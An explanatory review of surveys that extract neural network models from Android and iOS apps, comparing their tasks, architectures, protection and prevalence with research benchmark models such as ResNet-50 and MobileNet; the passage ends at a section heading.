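# AI models found in consumer apps and how they differ from the models used in research benchmarks

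## Deployed models, benchmark models and the surveys that compare them

Many consumer apps contain small neural networks that run on the user's phone. Camera apps use them to find and retouch faces, keyboards to guess the next word, and banking apps to read a card or an identity document. A model that runs on the phone or computer itself rather than on a server is called an *on-device model*. The broader term *deployed model* covers any trained model that is included in, or called by, a product people use.

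In 2017, Facebook, Apple, Tencent, Baidu and Google each released software for running neural networks on phones, which gave app developers a practical way to ship on-device models (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019, *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*). Running a model on the phone keeps private data there, lets the feature work offline and saves the developer a server bill. By 2026 the models meant for phones included language models. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on on-device AI and defences against them, lists two small variants of Google's Gemma 4 as examples.

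Research on the safety of neural networks mostly uses different models from those in consumer apps. Researchers usually test a new attack or defence on one of a few well-known networks trained on public photographs, such as ResNet-50. Since 2018, several teams have downloaded apps in bulk, extracted the model files and studied them, gathering evidence on whether the results also hold for the networks in people's phones.

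### One model, from training to the phone

One example in Huang and colleagues' 2026 review is an app that photographs a patch of skin and warns of a possible melanoma. Its model starts as an *architecture*, an arrangement of *layers*. Each layer takes in an array of numbers and puts out another, so engineers treat the whole as a graph, with layers as the nodes and data flowing along the edges. How a layer changes its input depends on its *weights*, which are numbers learned in training. *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) gives the example of MobileNet, a network that Google designed for phones, whose first layer outputs a grid of 112 by 112 points with 32 values at each. Further layers condense the grid until only a few scores remain. In the skin app, these might be one for melanoma and one for a harmless mole.

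To train the model, the developer feeds it labelled photographs and measures its error with a *loss* function J. The *gradient* of J with respect to a weight w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. An algorithm called backpropagation computes it for every weight, working from the last layer back to the first. Training then shifts each weight a little against its gradient,

w ← w − η · ∂J/∂w,

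where η is a small step size, and repeats this over the whole collection of photographs many times. The work takes a great deal of data and computing power, so developers usually do it on servers before they release the app. Many start from a published model and retrain only its last layers, a shortcut called fine-tuning.

The phone only has to run the finished model, a step known as inference, so the developer converts the model into a file made for running it. The file's format depends on the *runtime*, the software library that loads and executes it. Google's LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite) uses .tflite, Apple's Core ML uses .mlmodel, and ExecuTorch uses .pte. Conversion turns the model's layers into *operators*, single computing steps such as a convolution or an addition, each of which needs a matching routine in the runtime. It often also includes *quantisation*, which stores the model's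 numbers at lower precision to save space and time.

Conversion also discards information used only for training. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical in-app model as having lost the ability to backpropagate. Conversion also removes attributes of the model's operators, such as the number and size of a convolution's filters. Anyone who wants to compute gradients from the converted file must first rebuild a trainable version of the model.

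The converted file goes into the *app package*, which the phone uses to install the app. On Android this is an APK, a zip archive of compiled code, images, fonts and other resources (Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2021, *Smart at what cost?*). The model is usually in the APK's assets folder (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*). The package may also include a list of labels, because the model outputs only numbers and the app has to match each score to a word.

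When the user takes a photograph, the app's own code resizes it and rescales the pixel values to the range the model requires. This step is called *preprocessing*. The app then passes the resulting array to the runtime, which reserves memory, sends each operator to the main processor, the graphics chip or a dedicated AI chip, and returns the scores. The app's code then turns the scores into a message on the screen.

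Preprocessing is easy to overlook, but it can change a model's output. Wu and colleagues took an object detector from an Android app that resizes each picture to 300 by 300 pixels. When the picture was resized to 256 by 256 instead, the same model gave a wrong result. A tester who has only the model file is therefore missing part of the deployed system, which may be the cause of a strange output.

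### Model populations and benchmark models

A *model population* is the set of all models in use within some boundary, counted by a stated rule. The boundary might be the free apps in one store on one day, or one phone's operating system. The counting rule can affect the results as much as the boundary does. Suppose forty apps contain the same face detector and ten others each contain a model found in no other app. The face detector then makes up 80% of the *model copies* (counting each file in each app) but one eleventh of the *unique models* (counting identical files once). Weighting by downloads would give a third figure.

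A *benchmark model* is a model that researchers routinely use to test methods. Strictly, the term covers both the architecture and the data used to train it. ResNet-50 and VGG are image-recognition architectures from the mid-2010s, and MobileNet is a lighter design. The usual training sets are ImageNet, which in its common form has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Xu and colleagues report that ResNet-50 uses 200 MB of memory and 4 billion arithmetic operations per inference, while MobileNet uses 54 MB and 500 million operations.

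MobileNet also shows why the definition includes training data. When trained on ImageNet, it is a benchmark model. If a developer retrains it to recognise bank cards and ships it in a payment app, it becomes a deployed model with mostly the same layers but different weights.

Researchers have good reasons to reuse the same few networks. The weights and data are free to download, and comparing two attacks means little unless both are tested on the same model. Testers also know what input the model takes and what output it should give. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a standard image classifier should label a picture of a panda "panda", but for a model taken from an app, testers have to find this information in the program code. Gradients are also easy to get. *DeepXplore* (2017) presented an early tool that used them to search for inputs on which similar networks disagree, and reported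 a trial on 15 models trained on five popular datasets.

Models in apps are much harder to obtain than benchmark models. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes loan apps that loaded their models only after the user had registered with a local phone number and bank account. Obtaining one of these models could take hours.

None of these reasons depends on whether the networks resemble those in products. Deng and colleagues observe that the evidence that neural networks are vulnerable to attack came from popular models such as VGG and ResNet on open datasets, so it was unclear how far the models in apps share the weakness.

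### Adversarial examples, white-box and black-box tests

The safety test that recurs most in this literature uses *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gives a wrong output. Take a model M with weights θ that classifies a picture x correctly, so that M(x) = y. The attacker looks for a picture x′ that a person can hardly tell from x but for which M(x′) ≠ y. The classic recipe uses the gradient again, this time with respect to the pixels. In its simplest form, the fast gradient sign method,

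x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is a *white-box* test, because it needs the model's weights and gradients. In a *black-box* test the attacker has only the outputs to go by. He can probe the model with many variants of a picture, or train a substitute model on similar data, attack the substitute and try the altered pictures on the real target. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, add a grey-box case for Apple's Core ML, whose models they treat as having a readable structure and hidden weights. Results usually come as an *attack success rate*, which can mean the share of altered inputs that fool a model or the share of models on which the attack works. The two can lie far apart, and Deng and colleagues define a separate measure for each.

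### The main surveys

Eight studies of extracted models supply most of the evidence. Seven took their models from apps. The eighth, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), examined models that Apple builds into its operating systems, where they sort text messages, predict battery charging and analyse the photo library. In the table, "before" marks the date a paper appeared, by which time the researchers must have had their apps.

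| Survey | Date of collection | Source | Examined | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Early June and early September 2018 | Google Play | 16,500 apps in each crawl | Which apps use deep learning, for what, and with what kind of model? |
| Sun and colleagues | Before February 2020 | Google Play, Tencent My App, 360 Mobile Assistant | 46,753 apps | How many apps protect their models, how well, and what does a theft cost? |
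| Almeida and colleagues | 14 February 2020 and 4 April 2021 | Google Play | 16,653 apps in the 2021 crawl | Which models do developers ship, how do they run on different phones, and which optimisations do they use? |
| Huang and colleagues (2021) | Before January 2021 | Google Play | 62,822 apps | How similar are the models, how many derive from public ones, and how robust are those? |
| Wu and colleagues | Before May 2022 | Five app marketplaces | About 15,000 apps | Can a tool test the robustness of models in apps automatically and at scale? |
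| Deng and colleagues | Before November 2022 | Android apps | 62,583 apps | Do published attacks work on real models in apps? |
| Hu and colleagues | Up to 30 September 2022 | Apple App Store | 2,907 apps | What models do iPhone apps contain, why do they differ from the Android versions, and how robust are they? |
| Agyemang and colleagues | Partly July and August 2026 | Six operating-system images and two devices | 1,137 model files and bundles | Which models does Apple ship, how do they react to hostile input, what can someone do who reads or alters them, and how fast do they run? |

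The seven app surveys describe the stores as they stood in 2022 or earlier, and the apps have changed since then. None of the surveys used a random sample of all apps. Xu and colleagues and Almeida and colleagues both took up to 500 of the most popular free apps in each Google Play category. Almeida and colleagues estimated that this was about 0.6% of the store in 2021. But downloads are heavily concentrated among a few popular apps, so the sample probably covers much of what people had on their phones.

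Other choices bias the samples more. More than two thirds of the apps that Sun and colleagues examined came from one Chinese store, 360 Mobile Assistant. Huang, Hu and Chen crawled categories related to images, so it is unsurprising that image models predominate in their results. Hu and colleagues began with 2,312 top free iPhone apps, then added 205 that they found by searching for typical AI features and 390 whose Android versions contained models. These additions were a sensible way to find more models, but they make the full sample a poor basis for estimating how common such models were in the App Store. The Apple census uses a different unit. Agyemang and colleagues count files, including loose blocks of weights, across several versions of Apple's systems, so the same model can be counted once for each version.

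The surveys provide evidence on how deployed models differ from benchmark models and which of those differences change the result of a safety test. The second question is harder because it is not obvious in advance which differences affect robustness. A deployed model may be smaller than ResNet-50, do a different task, store its numbers at lower precision or depend on code that only the app contains.

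A difference can also stop an attack from running without making the model any safer. If a converted file yields no gradients, a standard white-box attack fails, but an attacker with a tool like that of Wu and colleagues can rebuild a version that does yield them and try again. A low attack success rate on extracted models may therefore mean that the models resist the attack, or only that the attack program could not process the files. Other differences may help the attacker. Many developers fine-tune public models, and Huang, Hu and Chen built their attack on this practice. An attacker who identifies the public original can prepare adversarial examples on it and use them against the app.

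## How surveys find, extract and count models

The surveys of Android apps follow much the same procedure. Researchers download a set of apps, search each one for signs of a neural network, check that the files they find are models, remove duplicates and work out what each remaining model does. Every step loses some models, often of particular kinds, especially commercial models that check faces and identity cards. The procedure therefore affects what we can learn from the surveys about deployed models in general.

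### Choosing the apps

Most teams start from a store's lists of popular apps. Xu and colleagues used lists covering 33 Google Play categories, and more than two thirds of the apps were the same in both of their crawls. Because Google Play offers different apps depending on region and device, Almeida and colleagues built a crawler that imitated a Samsung S10 with a British account. They repeated the download while imitating a phone three Android generations older and found no sign that developers ship different models to different phones.

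Other teams sampled apps differently. Between May 2020 and October 2021, Deng and colleagues collected up to 1,000 top apps in each of 24 Google Play categories, 22,632 in all, and added 39,951 top apps from other stores. In June 2021, Wu and colleagues downloaded about 5,000 of the most popular apps from each of five stores other than Google Play (APKPure, 360, Baidu, Xiaomi and Anzhi). Removing identical packages reduced their sample from 25,000 to about 15,000. Sun and colleagues focused on novelty, collecting apps that Google Play labelled "trending" or "new" and all recently updated apps in two Chinese stores.

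### Detecting models and checking the files

An app that runs a neural network on the phone nearly always contains a runtime, whose code includes text that identifies it. Xu and colleagues noticed that libraries using Google's TensorFlow always include the string "TF_AllocateTensor", and their tool searched for such strings from 16 runtimes. For runtimes that offer only a Java interface, it converted the app's code into a readable form and looked for known class names. To find runtimes that developers had written themselves, it also searched for general terms such as "convolution" and "neural network". The team then checked the matches by hand.

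A library string shows only that an app can run a network. To find the networks themselves, Almeida and colleagues built gaugeNN, a tool that compares the files in an app package with a list of 69 known model formats. Many of these formats can hold any structured data, so a matching file name is weak evidence. gaugeNN also checks each file's contents for a signature, such as the characters "TFL3" at a known position in a TensorFlow Lite model.

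File names do not reliably identify models. When Sun and colleagues inspected 100 machine-learning apps by hand, 24 followed no clear naming convention. The most common ending among the model files they found, both on Google Play and in 360 Mobile Assistant, was ".bin", which many other kinds of file also use. Their tool, ModelXRay, first selected files whose ending or folder suggested a model. It then discarded files of 8 KB or less, files with implausible endings such as ".jpg", and all files from apps without a machine-learning library.

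Such rules sometimes pick up the wrong file. Deng and colleagues extracted 991 candidate files from 568 apps and spent two weeks examining them. They rejected 31 (3.1%), which left 960 models. The rejected files were configuration files with the same extension as a TensorFlow model, and ten of them were named METADATA.pb. Sun and colleagues checked samples of 100 files and found 3 errors in the Google Play sample and 9 in the Chinese one.

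Missed models are harder to count, because nobody knows which apps contain them. Deng and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the 57,000 apps in which their tool had found no sign of deep learning, and none of the 100 used it. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because zero in 100 is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 3%, or some 1,700 overlooked apps.

Sun and colleagues ran a more demanding test of ModelXRay, using 219 apps that they knew used machine learning and 219 that an earlier study had labelled as not using it. The tool missed 30 of the machine-learning apps, all of which relied on runtimes missing from its keyword list. The paper reports a false negative rate of 6.8%, but that figure divides the 30 by all 438 apps. Only the 219 machine-learning apps could have been missed, so the rate is 13.7%.

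### Extraction and duplicates

When a model file is readable, researchers extract it by unzipping the app package and copying the file. In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues class this as static analysis, as distinct from dynamic analysis, in which researchers observe an app while it runs, and side-channel methods, which infer details of a model from the traces it leaves when it runs. Researchers can use dynamic analysis to extract some encrypted models, since an app normally has to decrypt its model before using it.

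Running apps takes far longer than unpacking them. Deng and colleagues' tool took an average of 1.25 minutes to find and extract the models in an app. Sun and colleagues allowed up to two hours for each app they ran, because someone had to find the right screen and trigger the feature by hand. They could therefore run only a sample of apps.

Researchers then remove duplicates by computing a *hash* of each file, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical files and almost certainly different for any others. Deng and colleagues reduced 960 model copies to 245 unique models this way, Almeida and colleagues reduced 1,666 to 318, and Wu and colleagues reduced 3,845 to 800.

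Hashing treats files as different models if even one byte differs, so two "unique models" may contain nearly the same network. Wu and colleagues counted 153 unique models from SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition software, whereas Deng and colleagues, who also compared hashes, counted two. Wu and colleagues attribute their high count to the company's *software development kit* (SDK), a bundle of code and models that app developers license. Different apps contain different versions of the SDK, and the models change with the version. About 80% of the models that Wu and colleagues found in private formats did similar work, such as locating a face or the points on it. The low count in the other survey may come from a different mix of apps or a different definition of one model in a private format.

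### Working out what a model does

An extracted model rarely comes with a description. Xu and colleagues classified apps by their use of deep learning, based on the apps' descriptions and contents, and left out ten apps whose use they could not confirm. In the 2021 Google Play survey, three machine-learning researchers examined each model's name, layer types, and input and output dimensions, then decided its task by majority vote.

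Deng and colleagues automated much of this work. Their tool starts at the line of code where the app runs the model and traces the data in both directions. It traces the model's input back to a known source. The input is an image if that source is an Android function that creates a bitmap, and sound if the function records audio. The model's input layer gives the size of the input. For example, (1, 224, 224, 3) means one image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels.

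The tool also traces the model's output forward to the code that interprets it. A list of probabilities usually comes from a classifier, four numbers from a model that draws a box around a detected object, and a grid of numbers from a model that labels every pixel. To find what each score means, the tool looks for a label file, which accompanied 483 of the 960 copies, or reads the labels from the branches in the app's code.

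The team also had a way of matching outputs to labels by experiment. They ran labelled pictures through a model and kept those for which it chose some output k with a confidence above 0.7. If n(k) is the number of pictures kept for output k, and n(k, ℓ) is how many of them carry the label ℓ, the tool assigns the most common label to k only if

n(k, ℓ) / n(k) > 0.8.

Suppose 50 pictures strongly trigger output 3 and 45 of them show cats. The ratio is 0.9, so output 3 means "cat". The method works only if the test pictures include the right category, which is likely for cats but much less likely for the categories in a specialised medical model.

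Deng and colleagues tested the tool's results on sample inputs and confirmed 853 of the 880 input sources and 509 of the 562 sets of output labels it had identified. The tool was usually right when it reached an answer, but the 509 confirmed sets of labels cover little more than half of the 960 copies. For many deployed models, researchers have the file but no verified account of what its output means, so they cannot tell whether an altered picture has produced a wrong answer.

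### Models that the surveys miss

Encryption is the best-measured cause of missing models, thanks to Sun and colleagues. They recognised encrypted files by their *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the bytes in a file are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of bytes with the value i. The maximum is 8, for a file in which all 256 byte values are equally common. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and encrypted ones scored close to 8. The team excluded compressed files, which also score high, and set the threshold at 7.99.

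By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps with on-device models (41%) left them unprotected, and 866 protected them. These counts are approximate because the threshold was the average entropy of a small sample of encrypted files, and some encrypted models probably fell just below it. The tool also produced false positives, as two of 23 Google Play apps it had flagged for encryption turned out not to use any.

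The paper's best-known figure is that the team obtained models from 66% of the protected apps. The team ran 82 of the 866 protected apps, got the machine-learning feature to work in 29, and obtained a model from 18 of those. That is 62% of the 29, not 66%, and only 22% of the 82. Most of the failures were unrelated to the encryption. Some apps would not install on the test phones, and the team could not register for many of the loan and banking apps. The 62% is evidence that encryption gave weak protection once an app was running. The 22% is more useful for judging how many protected models end up in a survey, and it is close to the result of Deng and colleagues, who extracted models from 13 of 70 protected apps (19%) but from 241 of 246 unprotected ones (98%).

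The share of apps that protect their models varies by app store and software supplier, which skews surveys that only unpack files. Sun and colleagues found that 26% of machine-learning apps on Google Play protected their models, compared with 59% in Tencent's store and 66% in 360 Mobile Assistant. A survey that only unpacks files will capture most of the relevant apps in Google Play but only about a third of those in 360. More than 79% of the apps with SenseTime's software protected their models, compared with about 20% of those with TensorFlow or with ncnn, Tencent's open-source runtime.

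Many of the protected models check people's identities. Sun and colleagues counted 872 apps with *liveness detection*, which tests whether the camera is pointed at a living person or a photograph, or 59% of all the machine-learning apps they found. They identified these apps from text in the libraries, without opening any model. A collection of readable model files is therefore likely to contain too many models in open formats and too few commercial identity checks, even though a successful attack on an identity check could do more harm than one on a photo filter.

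Developers may obfuscate a model by replacing meaningful layer names with random characters, which leaves it usable but hard to interpret, or by compiling it into program code, so that the package contains no separate model file. Deng and colleagues found 16 compiled models and could not extract any of them. Surveys also differ on whether obfuscation counts as protection. Xu and colleagues reported that 39.2% of the models they discovered in 2018 were obfuscated and 19.2% encrypted, while Sun and colleagues counted only encryption as protection, because a thief can still run an obfuscated model. The two surveys' figures for "unprotected" models are therefore not comparable.

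Researchers often cannot open model files in proprietary formats. Deng and colleagues collected 960 model copies, but only 587 would load outside their apps, and the team's statistics on model internals cover only those 587. Wu and colleagues collected 800 unique models, of which 428 came from company SDKs or runtimes that the team could not identify. For their robustness tests, they chose 100 models, all in TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite format.

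Finally, an app can download its model after installation. Sun and colleagues estimated how common this is by counting apps that had a machine-learning library but no model. They found 109, including 45 on Google Play, compared with 178 Google Play apps that did contain models. They concluded that the 109 apps must download their models later. This is plausible, but an app would look the same if its library was left over from an abandoned feature or its model was in a format the survey didn't recognize. The count also leaves out apps that ship with one model and download another.

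Deng and colleagues found four apps that downloaded models while running. One of them contained a zero-byte file named thin.tflite and fetched the actual model over the network. Almeida and colleagues found no models in Google Play's official channels for delivering extra files in April 2021, but their tool, gaugeNN, did not track downloads from developers' own servers. App packages also do not include models that belong to the operating system or run in the cloud.

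### Why the prevalence figures differ

Estimates of how many apps contain on-device models vary widely between surveys. The table lists the main figures and the conditions under which each team obtained them.

| Survey | Crawl | Stores and selection | What counts | Apps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | September 2018 | Google Play, top 500 free apps per category | Signs of a deep-learning library, checked by hand | 211 of 16,500 | 1.3% |
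| Sun and colleagues | Before February 2020 | Google Play and two Chinese stores, trending, new or recently updated apps | Library and model file | 1,468 of 46,753 | 3.1% |
| Almeida and colleagues | April 2021 | Google Play, top 500 free apps per category | Machine-learning library | 377 of 16,653 | 2.3% |
| | | | Extracted model | 342 of 16,653 | 2.1% |
| Deng and colleagues | May 2020 to October 2021 | Google Play, top 1,000 per category, and top apps in other stores | Signs of deep learning in code or files | 5,573 of 62,583 | 8.9% |
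| | | | Model found | 568 of 62,583 | 0.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | June 2021 | Five other stores, about 5,000 top apps each | Method of Xu and colleagues | 3,064 of about 15,000 | About 20% |

Growth over time accounts for part of the spread. Xu and colleagues counted 166 deep-learning apps at the start of a three-month period in 2018 and 211 at the end. But between the two Google Play surveys with nearly the same selection rule, the share rose only from 1.3% in 2018 to 2.3% in 2021.

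Sun and colleagues show the effect of the store most clearly, because they used the same detector on all three stores. They found on-device models in 1.40% of the Google Play apps, 3.55% of those in 360 Mobile Assistant and 7.25% of those in Tencent's store. Some of that gap comes from the mix of apps, since two thirds of their Google Play sample was in categories they grouped as "other", where fewer than 1% of the apps had models. Without that group, the shares are 2.3%, 4.1% and 9.4%. The order also doesn't hold in every category. Among image apps, 10.3% of those on Google Play had models, compared with 3.2% of those in 360, whose higher overall share is due in large part to business and news apps.

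The measured prevalence also depends strongly on app popularity. The September 2018 crawl covered 500 apps in each of 33 categories, and the median deep-learning app ranked 89th in its category. About half of the 211 deep-learning apps, or roughly 106, were therefore among the 2,937 apps in the top 89 of their categories, a share of 3.6%. The share among the remaining apps was about 0.8%. If Xu and colleagues had stopped at rank 89, they would have reported almost three times the prevalence with the same store, date and detector.

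Within a single crawl, results depend most on what is counted. Deng and colleagues describe 5,573 apps as equipped with deep learning, but found models inside the packages of only 568, about a tenth as many. Almeida and colleagues also identified apps by their libraries before looking for models, but the second step eliminated only 35 of their 377 apps, so Deng and colleagues probably used much looser initial criteria.

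No single cause explains the figure of about 20% from Wu and colleagues. They nominally followed the detection method of Xu and colleagues, but their detector must have recognised many company SDKs, since ByteDance's Volcengine alone supplied 167 of their 800 unique models. The choice of app stores cannot fully explain the figure either. Deng and colleagues took 39,951 apps from alternative stores in an overlapping period. Even if all 568 of their apps with models had come from those stores, the share there would have been 1.4%, or at most 14% using the looser count of 5,573. The 20% figure may reflect a combination of very popular apps, stores where face-checking SDKs are common, and a detector that recognises those SDKs, but the published numbers are not enough to separate these effects.

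The firmest estimate of the share of popular free Google Play apps that contain a model is 2.1%, from April 2021, because Almeida and colleagues checked the files and counted only apps from which they had obtained a model. The figure is a lower bound because static extraction misses some models.

### Four ways to count models

Even with an agreed list of apps and models, "the share of deployed models" can mean at least four things. It can be a share of model copies or of unique files. It can also be *install-weighted*, with each copy counted once per install of its app, or *use-weighted*, with each model counted once every time a phone runs it.

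A survey's total can depend heavily on whether it counts copies or unique models. Deng and colleagues collected 106 copies of models from SenseTime and 110 from Megvii, both Chinese face-recognition companies, but each company's copies reduce to two unique models.

| Supplier or format | Copies | Share of 960 copies | Unique models | Share of 245 unique models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime and Megvii | 216 | 22.5% | 4 | 1.6% |
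| TensorFlow Lite | 337 | 35.1% | 128 | 52.2% |
| All others | 407 | 42.4% | 113 | 46.1% |

TensorFlow Lite models are about one and a half times as common as SenseTime and Megvii models together when counted by copies, and 32 times as common when counted by unique files. Unique files are better for measuring how varied developers' models are, and copies for measuring what a typical app contains. The choice also affects safety results. If researchers report the share of unique models on which an attack succeeds, the four SenseTime and Megvii models make up 1.6% of the total, although each accounts for 54 copies on average.

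The number of unique files also depends on how many versions of an SDK a crawl happens to collect. SenseTime's 153 files would make up 19% of the unique models in Wu and colleagues' collection, compared with 0.8% in Deng and colleagues'.

The surveys report copies and unique files, but none weights models by installs. Xu and colleagues came closest, finding that the 211 deep-learning apps in their sample made up 1.3% of its apps but 11.9% of its downloads. On-device models therefore reached many more people than the share of apps suggests, but the figures don't identify which models those people had.

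The number of apps containing a model does not measure how many people have it on their phones. Sun and colleagues list a face detector found in 77 apps and a camera filter found in a single app with 100 million downloads. The paper identifies only one of the face detector's apps, which had 5.8 million downloads. The other 76 would need to average more than about 1.2 million each for the detector to exceed the filter in total downloads. Downloads are themselves only a rough substitute for installs, because people delete apps and change phones.

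Ranking models by how often they run could produce yet another order. A keyboard may run its model at every tap, while a bank's app may read an identity card once, when the customer opens an account. Some models may never run. Deng and colleagues point out that certain SDKs, such as Google's Firebase, bring models into apps that do not need them. Weighting the figures by use would require records from people's phones, which none of the surveys collected.

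## Tasks, architectures and sizes

Most models that researchers have extracted from apps process images. Almeida and colleagues identified the task of 1,531 of the 1,666 model copies in their April 2021 crawl of Google Play, and 1,495 were vision models (89.7% of all copies, or 97.6% of those with a known task). Of the rest, 17 handled text, 15 handled sound and 4 handled motion-sensor readings, for example to detect car crashes in an insurance app. Deng and colleagues, whose apps date from May 2020 to October 2021, found a lower share of image models (675 of 960 copies, or 70%) and far more audio models (126, or 13%). More than half of those audio models came from photo, video and beauty apps, which is surprising and may point to a labelling problem. Agyemang and colleagues report a different mix among Apple's own system models, with many tree ensembles and text classifiers.

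Xu and colleagues counted apps instead of models. Of the 211 deep-learning apps in their September 2018 crawl, 149 used deep learning on images, 26 on text and 24 on sound. The most common use was retouching faces and photos (97 apps), followed by face detection (52). The team judged a use to be a core feature if it probably ran every time someone used the app and the app would be badly impaired without it. By that definition, deep learning was a core feature of 171 apps (81%). Reading text was a core feature of the scanning app Adobe Scan but not of the payment app Alipay, which used it to read identity cards. The measure therefore reflects how much an app relies on a model, but not how much harm a wrong answer could do.

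### How many models classify images

The difference between classifying a whole picture and detecting objects in it matters because most work on adversarial attacks and defences has concerned classification, as Huang and colleagues noted in their 2021 survey. An attack on a classifier only has to change the top label, but an attack on a face detector might have to make the box around the face disappear. A success rate measured on classifiers therefore has no direct equivalent for face detectors.

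The surveys disagree widely about how common image classifiers are.

| Survey and crawl date | What was counted | Image classification | Most common vision task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, September 2018 | 149 apps that use deep learning on images | 11 (7%) | Photo beauty, 97 |
| Almeida and colleagues, April 2021 | 1,495 copies of vision models | 7 (0.5%) | Object detection, 788 |
| Deng and colleagues, May 2020 to October 2021 | 675 copies of image models | 465 (69%) | Image classification, 465 |
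| Wu and colleagues, June 2021 | 100 unique vision models selected for testing | 11 (11%) | Style transformation, 54 |

The largest conflict is between the two middle rows, and labelling explains part of it. Deng and colleagues' tool sorted models by the form of their output, so it normally labelled a model that produced a list of probabilities as a classifier, while Almeida and colleagues sorted models by purpose. For example, Deng and colleagues found a nudity filter in 19 apps and described it as an image classifier with two labels. Almeida and colleagues listed nudity detection (5 copies) and object recognition (14 copies) separately from image classification, which left only seven models in that category.

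But differences in labels alone cannot explain the gap. Even a very generous rule, which counts every vision model in the April 2021 crawl as a classifier unless it detects objects, faces or text, gives 325 classifiers. That is 22% of the vision models, still far below 69%.

The rest of the gap comes mainly from the detectors. Almeida and colleagues counted 1,170 models that detect objects or faces or recognise text. Deng and colleagues counted 168 in a comparable group, although theirs came from almost four times as many apps. If Deng and colleagues had also found 1,170, their 465 classifiers would have made up 28% of the image models, close to the 22% from the generous rule.

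Bundled software kits probably account for many of the extra detectors. The April 2021 collection contained only 318 unique models across all tasks, so at least 470 of its 788 object detectors must have been repeats. Google's Mobile Vision kit is a likely source, since Huang and colleagues attributed 182 identical models in their own collection to it. Kits also affected the survey by Deng and colleagues. If they labelled all 216 of their SenseTime and Megvii copies as classifiers, those copies would make up nearly half of the 465 classifiers they counted. Almeida and colleagues' results contain no models in either company's format.

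It is still unclear why Deng and colleagues found so few detectors. A different mix of stores does not fully explain this, because their sample included 22,632 top apps from Google Play, more than the entire April 2021 crawl. Yet they found 337 TensorFlow Lite models, compared with 1,436 in that crawl. They also extracted an average of 1.7 models from each app with models, while Almeida and colleagues extracted 4.9. Their tool may have missed some models in apps where it found others, perhaps because it located files by following the code that loads them. Their check for missed models would not have revealed this, since it covered only apps with no sign of deep learning.

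Deng and colleagues' figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many apps contain an ImageNet-style classifier. Their broad label is more useful to someone planning attacks, because a standard attack on a classifier needs a list of scores and works the same way whether those scores refer to dog breeds or nudity. The other three surveys suggest that general image classification is a minority task in apps.

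### Security-critical tasks

Deng and colleagues reviewed the tasks of their 245 unique models by hand and judged about 20 to 30% of the models (49 to 74) to be security-critical. Their examples are face recognition (23 models), identity-card recognition (14), road-condition recognition (3) and malware detection (2). These add up to 42 models, or 17%, so even the 20% estimate includes tasks that they do not name. The width of the range suggests that many models were hard to classify.

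One model in the collection came from Nexar, a dashcam app with about a million downloads, and recognised whether a traffic light was red, green or yellow. The finance models in the collection mainly recognised faces. Almeida and colleagues likewise found many models for identifying people and identity cards in finance apps. They suggested that the pandemic had encouraged banks to automate checks that staff used to make in person.

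The estimate of 20 to 30% is a share of unique models. The share of apps that depend on security-critical models could be considerably higher, because many apps use the same suppliers' face-recognition models and the surveys miss many protected identity checks.

Models that aren't part of a security system can also do serious harm. Huang and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier in the Palm Doctor app and a pothole detector in Tencent Map. A wrong answer from the skin cancer classifier could delay treatment even if nobody had attacked the model.

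### Convolutional networks

The most common architecture is the *convolutional neural network*, because most of the models work on images. Its main operator, the convolution, slides a small grid of weights called a filter across the input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the results. The same filter can therefore respond to an edge anywhere in the picture. Each filter produces one grid of numbers, called a channel, and later layers combine these channels to detect larger patterns such as an eye or a wheel.

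Xu and colleagues identified 87.7% of the models in their 2018 study as convolutional networks and 7.8% as recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and suit tasks such as predicting the next word. Huang and colleagues found 255 convolutional networks (96%) and 12 recurrent networks among 267 TensorFlow Lite models. Their convolutional share is higher partly because they focused on image-related apps.

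ResNet-50 is also a convolutional network, but it is much deeper than most of those in the 2018 apps. It has 50 main layers with weights, 49 of which are convolutions. Among the app models with any convolutions, Xu and colleagues found a median of five and a mean of 14.8. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of deep networks raised it.

MobileNet is much closer to the models in apps. Almeida and colleagues found that it was the most popular architecture across tasks, with variants for detection, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and estimating a person's pose. The most common design for object detection was FSSD, which combines information from several layers to find objects of different sizes in a single pass. BlazeFace, a very fast face detector for phones, was also common.

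Huang and colleagues measured the resemblance to published designs directly. They set aside the 182 identical models and compared the remaining 85 with those in TensorFlow Hub, Google's library of ready-made models. To do so, they wrote each model as a sequence of layers and looked for the longest series of matching layers that appeared in the same order in both. If that series has L layers and the two models have n₁ and n₂ layers, their structural similarity is

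2L / (n₁ + n₂).

Of the 85 app models, 43 scored above 0.8 for similarity to a published model. Two 30-layer models with 27 matching layers would score 0.9. Thirty of the 43 were closest to a MobileNet design, 21 of them to the plain classifier and nine to a detector built on it. The remaining matches included seven with DeepLabv3, a segmentation network. None of the matches was with ResNet or VGG, although the method could only find designs in the library.

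The nine detectors show that a model can share an architecture with a benchmark classifier while doing a different job. Many detectors begin with the layers of a classification network, called the backbone, and add layers that place the boxes. Huang and colleagues found several such connections between classifiers and models for other tasks. The low number of image classifiers in some surveys therefore makes the networks in apps seem less familiar to researchers than they are, although the final layers and the meaning of the output often differ.

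### Why MobileNet needs less arithmetic

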